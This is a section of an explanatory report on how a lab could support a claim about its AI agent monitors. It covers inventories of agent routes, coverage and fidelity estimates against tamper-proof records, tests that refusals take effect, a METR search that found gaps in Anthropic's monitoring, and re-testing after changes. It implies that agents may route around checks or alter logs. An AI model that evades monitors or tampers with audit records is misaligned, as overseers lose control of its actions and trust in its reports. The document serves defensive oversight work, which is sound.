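### What would support a claim about monitoring

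If a laboratory reports that its monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in tests, a reader would also need evidence for all three conditions to know whether the system in use performs as well.

The natural starting point is an inventory of the ways an agent can change files, start programs, use credentials, contact other systems and delegate work, along with the component that controls each. It should include employees' own scaffolds and automatic runs, which are easy to omit from a diagram of the official system. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), that calls for some of what is needed. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, it recommends allowlists of approved tools and inventories of the software components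 that agents use.

An inventory lists the events that should reach the monitor. To estimate how many did, engineers can compare the scaffold's log with a separate record, kept by the operating system or an outside service, of programs started, files changed and connections made. If the separate record contains 10,000 relevant events and the scaffold passed 9,800 of them to the monitor, the estimated coverage is 98%. If 9,702 of those 9,800 were described accurately, the estimated fidelity is 99%. The agent must not be able to alter the separate record, and engineers need to agree in advance on which events count.

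Matching the scaffold's log to a record of what happened on the agent's machine isn't simple, because one test command can start hundreds of programs and open thousands of files, while the log may contain only the original command. A reviewer has to decide whether that entry describes the later events well enough. The machine's record also won't show everything that a remote service does. Laboratories could start with a smaller set of serious events, such as changes to permissions, access to credentials and connections to new destinations.

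Several government bodies recommend records of this kind but don't set a minimum for coverage or fidelity. TechInformed reports that the joint guidance tells operators to monitor all agent operations, including tool calls, memory, decisions and actions, not only inputs and outputs. The Australian Signals Directorate separately suggested in July 2026 that organisations log both actions and outcomes and have a way to halt agents. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of an Australian government standard, recommends that agents barred from deleting audit logs be closely monitored to make sure they don't.

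Tests also have to show that decisions take effect. Engineers can send harmless test actions through every listed route to confirm that each one produces an accurate record and that a refusal stops the action before it has any effect. Success on one route is weak evidence about the others, and the number of tests limits how strong a claim can be about any single route. If 3,000 independent, representative tests all succeed, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.1%, at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't cover an adversary that looks for rare cases the tests missed, so a laboratory also needs people or models to search for gaps.

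rud.is describes one such search, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring pipeline and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. The findings are a reason to trust the monitoring more once the fixes are in place, but also evidence that the company's own testing had missed something.

Results go out of date when the system changes. A new tool can add a way around a check, a software update can change how the scaffold records an action, and an old instruction can start to have unintended effects, as one did before the cluster jobs disappeared. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends tracking changes in the agent's environment, constraints and authorisations. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify that the test environment is isolated before every cybersecurity evaluation, and to monitor the model's reasoning,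 actions and network activity during it. Zhu and colleagues recommend that vendors make security settings verifiable, which would let a laboratory confirm them automatically.

Repeating every test after every change would be slow, particularly for scaffolds that change daily. A lab could rerun a short set of tests on each release and the full set whenever someone adds a tool, changes permissions or switches models. The detection rate it reports would then apply to a named version of the scaffold and its tools, so readers could check whether the agents in use still match that version.
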